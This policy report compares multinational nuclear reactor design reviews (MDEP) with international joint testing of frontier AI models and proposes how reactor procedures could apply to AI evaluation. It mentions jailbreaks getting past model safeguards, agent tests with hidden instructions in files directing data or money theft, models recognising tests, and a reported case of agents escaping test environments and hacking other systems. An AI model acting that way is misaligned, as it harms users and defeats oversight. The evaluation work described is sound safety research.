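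The two newest groups started in November 2024. MDEP (2026), in its report for July 2023 to June 2024, traces them to recommendations made at the Antalya conference. About 300 people from 29 countries registered for an online workshop on high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which use gas instead of water to carry heat from the core. About 80 people, half of them online, took part in a second workshop, on small light-water reactors. The subjects evidently interested many more countries than belonged to the programme.

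Both groups cover a whole family of reactors. China already operates a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, while Russia and South Africa have design projects of their own. The members can therefore compare methods and safety criteria, but they are not all reviewing the same design. This partly reverses the 2015 decision to concentrate on individual designs. It also gives up the main advantage of the EPR and AP1000 groups, in which a fault found by one regulator was likely to exist in the others' plants too.

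The smaller programme publishes much less. The new documents listed for the year to June 2025 are two work plans and the proceedings of a workshop. The board had also provisionally approved two VVER technical reports. MDEP is looking for new members and now describes the main conditions for joining as committing to share expertise and paying an annual fee. It invites countries still exploring small or gas-cooled reactors, even though the same report repeats the older rule that members should have firm plans to build.

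### Early joint reviews of small reactors

Western regulators have mostly turned to smaller arrangements, often for small modular reactors. These reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts, and their vendors hope to make large sections in factories and sell the same design in many countries. Changing the design for each country, as happened with the EPR, would remove much of the saving. It is therefore best for regulators to find out where their requirements differ before the vendor has fixed the design.

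European regulators jointly reviewed Nuward, a French design with two 170-megawatt reactors in one plant. The French regulator, ASN, began the Joint Early Review in June 2022 with its Finnish and Czech counterparts. EDF, the designer, gave all three the same preliminary information on a few subjects, including passive cooling, computer codes and the risks of placing two reactors in one building. Each regulator compared the proposals with its own country's requirements. They then discussed where they agreed, where they differed and what EDF would need to show. The review did not approve the design, and its findings were not binding.

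The first phase ended in 2023. The Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined for the second, bringing the total to six. In July 2024, EDF decided to abandon the existing Nuward design and develop one based on proven technology. Conclusions about the old design's more unusual features lost much of their value, but what the regulators had learned about each other's requirements could still help with the new one. Changes are cheap when a design is reviewed early, but the vendor may change it so much that the regulators have to start again.

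The American and Canadian regulators, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, chose a two-country arrangement and signed a memorandum of co-operation on advanced and small reactors in August 2019. One of their joint reviews covered a Terrestrial Energy design in which the fuel is dissolved in molten salt. The usual list of accidents for a water-cooled reactor does not suit such a design, so the company had to explain how it would identify the events that could start an accident.

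The two regulators completed their joint review of that method in 2022. They did not license the reactor or judge whether it would survive each accident. The subject suited a joint review because any later safety analysis in either country would need a credible list of starting events. Correcting a mistake at this stage would also take much less work than correcting it after the company had analysed every accident on the list.

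Britain joined the two countries in a three-way memorandum in March 2024. World Nuclear News' *UK regulator highlights international collaboration on SMRs* lists the memorandum among the achievements in ONR's first report on international work on small reactors. Such agreements are easier to manage than MDEP because they involve fewer export rules and commercial interests. But they produce fewer independent opinions, and each regulator depends more on the other one or two.

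The IAEA has worked on common procedures through its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, launched in 2022. The initiative has separate parts for industry and regulators. The regulators have worked on ways to share information, review a design together before licensing, and use reviews completed by other countries. The initiative provides methods for national authorities and does not evaluate reactors itself. MDEP keeps in contact with it to avoid duplicating work.

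Outside MDEP, joint work between regulators also follows plans to build reactors. In June 2026 the Swedish utility Videberg Kraft chose the British company Rolls-Royce SMR to supply small reactors next to the existing Ringhals plant. By September the British and Swedish regulators had held a workshop on working together, according to *Building the foundations for regulatory collaboration* (2026), an ONR notice reposted by nuclear-news. Sweden had left MDEP seven years earlier, when it no longer had an EPR project, but it now had a reactor to review again.

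### British and American reviews in 2026

Britain and the United States went further in 2025 with the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, under which each regulator is meant to make more use of the other's assessments. JD Supra's *UK-US Nuclear Energy Deal* describes it as giving ONR and the NRC more influence in each other's procedures than the earlier memoranda that included Canada. The partnership also set targets for how long reviews should take. The NRC had recently shown that a short review was possible by approving a small NuScale reactor within 24 months.

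The British government wants to cut design assessments to two years (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026). Two American designs will test that aim. The first is X-energy's Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, whose assessment the energy department ordered in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). The assessment should take about three years, a year longer than the target, even though British assessors expect to receive design documents and safety analyses that the NRC has already reviewed (nuclear-news, *Centrica And X‑Energy Progress Nuclear Plans*, 2026).

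The second is Holtec's SMR-300, a pressurised water reactor of 320 megawatts. Its first British assessment ended in March 2026 after Step 2 (Environment Agency, *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment*, 2026). A design receives British acceptance only after the third and most detailed step. ONR found the safety documents comprehensive and logically organised, but raised 14 regulatory observations about possible shortfalls, any of which could become a fundamental problem if Holtec does not resolve it. Parts of the design were also too immature for ONR to judge, and Holtec was still developing some of them.

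The SMR-300 then became the pilot for closer co-operation with the NRC. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the British authorities had chosen Holtec's planned two-reactor plant at Palisades, Michigan, as the reference design for assessing the SMR-300 in Britain. ONR will therefore start from the US version. This could prevent the divergence that occurred with the EPR, where each country's changes accumulated separately. It could also save work, because the NRC and ONR would examine the same drawings and calculations.

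A common reference design helps only if it is reasonably complete, because ONR cannot use an American finding on a system that Holtec has not finished designing. American law may also change. World Nuclear News reports that several US states have joined a lawsuit against the federal licensing rules for advanced reactors. A British regulator that relies on an American review will need to know which rules the NRC applied and whether they are still in force.

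### The charge of a race to the bottom

Beyond Nuclear, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, called the pilot a "race to the bottom", meaning that the two governments were weakening safety reviews to help companies export reactors. In an article of 29 October 2026, reposted by nuclear-news as *US/UK collaborate for nuclear “race to the bottom”?* (2026), the group blames White House orders to cut American reviews from three or four years to two. It argues that British regulators would then import the results of a rushed review, and that the aim of "avoiding duplication of work" could leave difficult safety questions unanswered.

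Gregory Jaczko made a related objection inside the NRC in 2007, when he warned that a safety regulator should not help vendors sell reactors abroad. The new objection is more serious because two changes could reinforce each other. If the NRC has less time to find a fault and ONR is under pressure not to repeat the NRC's work, both may miss a problem like the one with the AP1000's condensate.

Other parts of Beyond Nuclear's case are less relevant to joint review. The group points out that Holtec has never designed, built and operated a light-water reactor, and that inspectors found signs of cracking in 1,163 steam generator tubes at the old Palisades reactor, which Holtec is trying to restart. The cracking may be evidence of how well Holtec looks after a plant, but it is of little use in judging the SMR-300's design or whether ONR can safely use the NRC's analysis of it.

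ONR's general position is that reviews can become more efficient without becoming less strict. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy on how inspectors should use established good practice, including practice from abroad, "without lowering the bar on safety". The policy came out before Beyond Nuclear's article and covers a wider subject, so it is not a direct reply. It is also a statement of intent, not evidence of what inspectors will do when a deadline is close.

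The British reforms also have critics who think they are moving too slowly. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found in September 2026 that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway, so there is little evidence yet about how the new system affects safety. The 14 observations on the SMR-300 will provide some evidence, because ONR raised them before the pilot began. Outsiders will be able to check whether Holtec answers each one with new evidence or a design change, or whether ONR closes it mainly because the NRC was satisfied.

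## How governments jointly test frontier AI models today

Governments test AI models together mainly through a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that study what advanced models can do and how they go wrong. The members have published three joint exercises, which they used to compare testing methods, not to decide whether a company could release a model. Tests before release happen separately, usually under an agreement between one government and one company.

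### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. AISI is the British member, and the American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both institutions originally had "safety" in their names.

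The Network later dropped the word too. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network aims to improve the science of testing AI so that results from different institutes are easier to compare. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would keep promoting American interests and high standards of measurement in the Network. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference.

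| Published | Models tested | Subjects | Languages | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14 in the multilingual test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests; hacking | 10 for harmful requests | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, Britain |

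### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the teams did not depend on the company for access. They wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same result, and they knew that most of the tests were too easy to reveal much about the model.

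Three teams gave the same model eight worked examples of school maths problems and asked it to reason step by step, but at first their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to two details: how each team's program picked the final answer out of the text, and how long an answer it allowed. If the limit cuts off the model's reasoning early, a correct solution can count as a mistake.

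| Institute | School maths, correct answers | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, corrected from 89.9% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The reading scores differed for another reason. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

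F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The American team asked the model to reason first, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The other two teams gave it only basic instructions. Debugging could not remove this difference, because each team's prompts were deliberate. A test score therefore depends partly on how hard the tester tried, and a government that makes little effort may underestimate what a model can do.

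The teams discussed publishing a range of scores for different prompts and registering their methods before a test begins. They also concluded that native speakers should help with tests in languages other than English. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the American team had given it worked examples only in English.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise tested how models respond in different languages. Singapore led the main part with Japan, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran two models on the prompts in all ten languages. A third model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and human reviewers from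 the institutes checked its marks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the two models tested gave acceptable responses 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, although both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time.

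Models often began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the automated judge repeatedly and mistakenly accepted these responses because of the warning. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The human reviews were also an imperfect standard, since most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

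Translating the prompts created a legal problem that better grading would not have solved. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. The request was harmless under Canadian law, so refusing it would have been the worse answer. Institutes that want a common test of illegal behaviour therefore have to agree on whose law applies.

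Britain led a smaller part on hacking, using a public set of challenges, Cybench, and an internal French test. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used the British institute's Inspect software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review because nobody had to reconcile different formats afterwards. The summary gives no success rates for the hacking tests, so readers cannot tell how much the language of the prompt mattered.

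### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. The American institute did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, which the institutes translated into eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to send stolen money did no damage.

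The tasks created three kinds of risk. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group, the danger was accidental. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a list of messages without noticing that one included a password.

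The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The comparison suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but it exaggerates the difference because some of the agents' failures showed a lack of skill and did no harm. An agent could fail by refusing an innocent request or, in the third group, by being unable to use its tools. The two exercises also used different models and tasks.

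Two automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, a worse result than the single judge's in the earlier exercise. They were usually too lenient. The institutes concluded that testers should examine the agent's whole sequence of actions and its stated reasoning, because an agent can plan something dangerous and then fail to complete it. They also recommended realistic tools, partly to make models less likely to detect that they are being tested.

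Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open-source models. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time. Making the output more random hurt one model's results but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write produced almost no extra successes, although a more capable model might have benefited more.

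The agents encountered faults in the simulated test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Testers could find these faults only by reading the transcripts, not from the scores alone. The tasks could still be solved by other means, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Members that take part in an exercise can have very different amounts of control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented roles of all ten members. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises. The United States did so only in the first, and Australia ran its own tests in the second and third. Canada and Kenya translated prompts, reviewed responses and analysed results, but there is no published record of either running a model.

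Kenya's part grew in the third exercise, when its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the test. Singapore still ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member to check their work in the first two languages.

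Adan and colleagues argue that each participant should receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred a smaller role. Canada's smaller role also shows that a lack of national wealth does not fully explain why some members do not run the models.

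### Written guidance in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026. The Network's main product that year was its first best-practice guidance, completed in July for independent organisations that test AI. Much of the advice deals with problems from the earlier exercises. Testers should define what they want to measure, choose suitable tests, record the settings and scoring rules, and keep improving their prompts until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the Network's current abbreviation, also has a section on debugging.

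Some questions remain open. The Canadian institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's method, but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or that future models could learn from. The French institute recommends starting with quick tests and asking which results would change a decision. In February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but UK AISI said best practice for this was unsettled. The members plan to work on agents next.

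### British and American tests before release

The Network's exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. Britain and the United States also tested new models before release. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and in August the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk.

The institutes then published two joint reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024 and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December. For a limited period before each release, they tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared them with those of earlier models. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model it tested. It also tried publicly known jailbreaks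 on Claude, and most of them got past the model's safeguards. Both reports came out after the companies had released the models, so outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay.

American testing has since grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Specialists from other government departments can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

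The announcement does not mention joint work with Britain or any plan to publish results, but IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the British institute access as well. Two institutes can test the same model without sharing a method or writing a joint report, and little public evidence shows how closely these two now work together.

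None of these agreements is known to let an institute block a release, though a bad test result could persuade a company to delay one. NIST describes the agreements' purpose as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements.

British access to American models also turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the United States had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic then restricted British access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили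 Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The US administration changed its mind within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October report that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The report does not suggest that they are required to do so.

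### Who can compel access or stop a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, also belongs to the Network and takes part in its shared research on testing.

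The first cases may test how far those powers extend. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after AI agents escaped from the companies' test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would have much less control over a model that a company is still developing than over one it already sells in Europe.

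The American government has relied more on informal pressure. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not check what the companies had to submit or what would happen after a worrying result.

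The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

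Access alone does not make an audit useful, because the auditor also needs the right records, enough time and a clear question to answer. A few days before the accord, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the results of outside evaluations useful, now that leading companies had promised to open their operations to evaluators.

State laws add some binding duties. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's first year. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

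A developer can also delay its own model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay would initially last six weeks and linked it to protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic set both the length of the pause and the test for ending it.

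### Contacts between the United States and China

China is outside the Network, so it and the United States discuss AI directly, government to government. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

President Trump and President Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human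 control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

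## Applying the reactor procedure to frontier AI models

Researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history rarely consider joint reviews of reactor designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. They cover the first atomic bombs, arms races, treaties, the IAEA and, more recently, how countries regulate nuclear power at home. The review does not discuss MDEP, and none of the arguments considered below uses MDEP as its example.

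Critics of nuclear comparisons say the two technologies differ too much. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when a policy will not transfer, because it helps to know why the policy would fail. This argument applies well to MDEP because the programme consisted of separate steps, and governments need not copy all of them.

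### Who takes part

MDEP admitted regulators from countries with firm plans to build a reactor. An equivalent rule for AI would admit institutes from almost every country, because people in most countries can use the leading models. Better criteria would be whether an institute can run the model itself and whether its government has a decision to make about the model.

Few institutes meet both conditions. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the chance to contribute tasks or translations. They cite the European Union's AI Office as an example of "execution without design", in which an institute runs tests that others designed. Yet the AI Office has the clearest legal powers of any member of the international testing network, which makes it the member best placed to act on the results.

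Adan and colleagues argue that access without control can make weaker participants more dependent on stronger ones. MDEP's members had some protection against this because each had its own reactor to review. An AI group could require any institute that relies on a result to be able to rerun part of the test. Institutes that cannot yet do this could attend as observers, as newcomers did in MDEP.

The lack of a licence is harder to make up for. Finland's regulator could withhold approval of Olkiluoto 3 until it had answers about the control systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. After the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back, British access took 17 days to restore. A British law could give the institute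 that power, but enforcing it against a company under contrary instructions from Washington would be harder.

Support for mandatory testing comes mostly from countries that do not host the leading developers. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain, France and Japan joined the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November, but the United States and China again did not. By contrast, MDEP's founders included the American and French regulators, whose countries were home to the main vendors.

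MDEP also kept China as a member after most Western regulators had left, whereas the AI network has never included China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues for working with rivals on evaluation because measuring a model is unlikely to advance AI capabilities directly. This argument is convincing for scoring rules and reporting formats, but less so for techniques that draw out a model's hidden abilities, because these could show a rival how to get more from its own models.

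### Confidential material and dangerous findings

The MDEP Library's two levels of access would suit many of a developer's documents, but an AI group should not keep the model's weights in such a library. Someone who steals a reactor drawing still needs a factory, fuel and a site, whereas someone who steals the weights already has the model and, with enough computers, can run it and remove its safeguards.

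Institutes can avoid holding the weights by sending their tests to the developer's servers or to a secure facility. Early experiments mentioned in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggest that such a facility could also keep the test questions private. The paper also warns that deeper joint testing may mean giving partners privileged access to the model and the testing systems, either of which could be compromised.

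Limited access also weakens the evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access and little information or time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. MDEP's specialists on EPR risk studies had a similar problem.

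Institutes could agree on a minimum level of access and ask every developer for it, without exchanging any secrets. Adan and colleagues cite a standard called AEF-1 that could be a starting point. Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to make open-ended queries, and ideally have access to the model's internal workings. They should also have enough computing power and time, and be free to choose their methods and present their own results. A developer would probably find it harder to refuse the same request from several governments than from one.

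MDEP's confidentiality protocol covers only trade secrets, so joint testing of AI models needs additional rules for dangerous findings. A tester may discover a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. The developer's commercial interests are a poor basis for deciding who should know about such findings. Members could tell each other how serious a finding is and which systems it affects, but give the working details only to the people who must fix the problem.

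The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, but the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. A government that classifies a result may be unable to warn its partners about it. Hatz describes a 2024 study in which Ding examined American nuclear-safety co-operation with Russia and China and found that more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Institutes therefore have a reason to practise exchanging ordinary findings before they need to exchange a dangerous one.

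### Comparing versions

When two risk estimates for the EPR disagreed, the cause could be differences in the reactors, the data or the analysts. An AI developer usually offers much the same model in many countries, so two institutes that get different scores can first look for the cause in their tests, as the network's members did with the school maths scores.

Repairs are also easier for AI models, because a developer can send one fix to every country, whereas Finland, France and Britain ended up with three different solutions to the EPR's control problem. But a weakness that every institute misses also reaches every country at once, so it helps if some institutes use different methods. In the third joint exercise, France and Korea tried different models, prompts and levels of randomness, according to UK AISI.

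*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes some specialisation among institutes. For example, one could study the inner workings of models and another could study whether models improve people's skills in biology. This would save effort, but it could leave nobody able to challenge the specialist. The AP1000's condensate problem came to light because Britain did not leave the passive cooling system to the American regulator. At least one other institute should therefore know each subject well enough to question the specialist's work.

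AI institutes do need to compare different set-ups of the same model. The same weights can run with or without safeguards, with or without a web browser, and with more or less time to reason. The European Commission noted after the third exercise that even small changes in test design can alter the results significantly. Institutes should record the set-up as carefully as MDEP recorded differences between plants.

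### Common positions

The network's guidance of July 2026 is the closest AI equivalent of an MDEP common position. The Paris signatories promised to go further, with common technical standards and a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. MDEP lists each regulator's stance on the cover of a common position. AI institutes could easily do the same, which would show whether each one had endorsed a method or simply not objected.

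Reactor regulators had much more to build on than AI testers, who are still arguing about how to score a model's answers. The regulators shared decades of IAEA standards and ideas such as the single failure criterion, yet they disagreed about how independent two computer systems needed to be.

Few of the AI institutes' rules are binding yet, which gives them one advantage over nuclear regulators. CEPA, a think tank, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations if every government develops its own standards. Reactor vendors already faced such a patchwork when MDEP started, and by then national codes were too entrenched to merge. AI institutes could agree on methods before their own standards become entrenched.

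A fixed list of tests would be a mistake. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws lessons from nuclear power, warns against superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures. Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores. Common positions should cover matters such as how many attempts a model gets, how people check an automated judge and what a report must contain. The questions can stay secret and change often.

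### The timing problem

The joint statement on the EPR's control systems came eleven months after Finland's first questions, which Areva's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) dates to December 2008. Positions that applied to all reactors took longer. MDEP approved its digital control group in March 2008, according to the NEA's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Working Group (DICWG)* page. Its *Common Position on Principle on Data Communication Independence* (2012) reached its second version in December 2012, and its *Common Position on the Treatment of Common Cause Failure Caused by Software* (2013) came out in June 2013.

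OpenAI's recent releases give a rough comparison. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from mid-July, called GPT-5.6 a recent release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* appeared in November and compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra. That makes two steps, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, in about four and a half months:

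4.5 months ÷ 2 = 2.25 months per release.

Any other versions in between would make the interval shorter. The table divides the time each joint task took by 2.25 months.

| Task | Time taken | OpenAI releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| American approval to credit a Chinese AP1000 test | Up to about 6 months | 3 |
| Finland's first questions to the joint statement on the EPR | 11 months | 5 |
| First meeting of the AI network to its best-practice guidance | 20 months | 9 |
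| Industry proposal to common position on first-plant-only tests | 35 months | 16 |
| Start of the digital control group to the revised position on data communication | 57 months | 25 |
| Start of the digital control group to the position on software failures | 63 months | 28 |

The figures make the problem look slightly worse than it is. Reactors take years to build, so the regulators had less reason to hurry, and the digital group was working on several other subjects at the same time. Release numbers are also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. But even if institutes worked twice as fast as the EPR regulators, a joint statement on one OpenAI model would still appear two or three releases later.

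A full joint review of each model therefore could not keep pace with releases, and neither could a negotiated text about one model's faults unless the developer delayed the release. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 was initially set at six weeks, a quarter of the time some of the Vogtle approvals took.

Institutes could share questions fast enough to keep pace with new models, because they don't have to agree on an answer before sending a question. MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report* credits shared questions with helping members make better-informed decisions. An institute that sees a model behave strangely could tell the others the same day. Test methods also last longer than models. A good rule for checking an automated judge can be used for many releases, although testers must keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. Institutes could spend years improving the methods, provided they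 test each new model with the current version instead of waiting for a better one.

### Crediting another institute's tests

MDEP's rules on first-plant-only tests are the most useful part of the programme for AI. They can help an institute decide whether to accept the results of an expensive test that a foreign counterpart has already run. The table adapts the main preconditions to AI.

| Rule for reactors | Version for an AI model |
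|---|---|
| Differences between the plants do not affect the result | Same weights, tools, safeguards and limits on computing, with a signed statement from the developer identifying the version |
| Adequate quality assurance and calibrated instruments | Test computers that work, automated judges that people have checked, and human reading of transcripts |
| Documented controls on translation | Review of prompts and answers by native speakers |
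| Access to all necessary data | Transcripts, code and settings for as long as the institute relies on the result |
| Chance to witness the test | Observers during the test, or access to its full logs |
| Independent expert panel for critical safety functions | One joint panel for the most dangerous abilities, appointed before testing starts |
| Vendor's statement on unexpected behaviour | Developer's statement, including any signs that the model recognised the test |
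| Tests of manufacturing and installation on every unit | Tests of local languages, laws and services in every country |
| No equivalent | Enough effort to draw out the model's abilities, with a record of methods and budget |

The last row has no equivalent in reactor testing because the flow through a pipe does not depend on the skill of the engineer who measures it. A model may fail at a task with a basic prompt and succeed with a better one, so a finding that it can do something dangerous is more conclusive than a finding that it cannot.

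MDEP allowed licensees to appoint an expert panel jointly, but the licensee at Vogtle did not decide early enough to do so. AI institutes could also appoint a joint panel if they decide early enough. Under the nuclear procedure, the licensee must also argue that a foreign test applies. Most AI models have no equivalent applicant, so the institute would have to do that work itself or persuade the developer to do it.

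### An illustrative case: three institutes and one model

In a hypothetical case, institutes in countries A, B and C have six weeks to test a model before its release. They want to know whether it can hack computers, help someone make a biological weapon or commit fraud in their countries' languages. Testing each ability takes one team three weeks, so an institute with a single team would need nine weeks to test all three alone.

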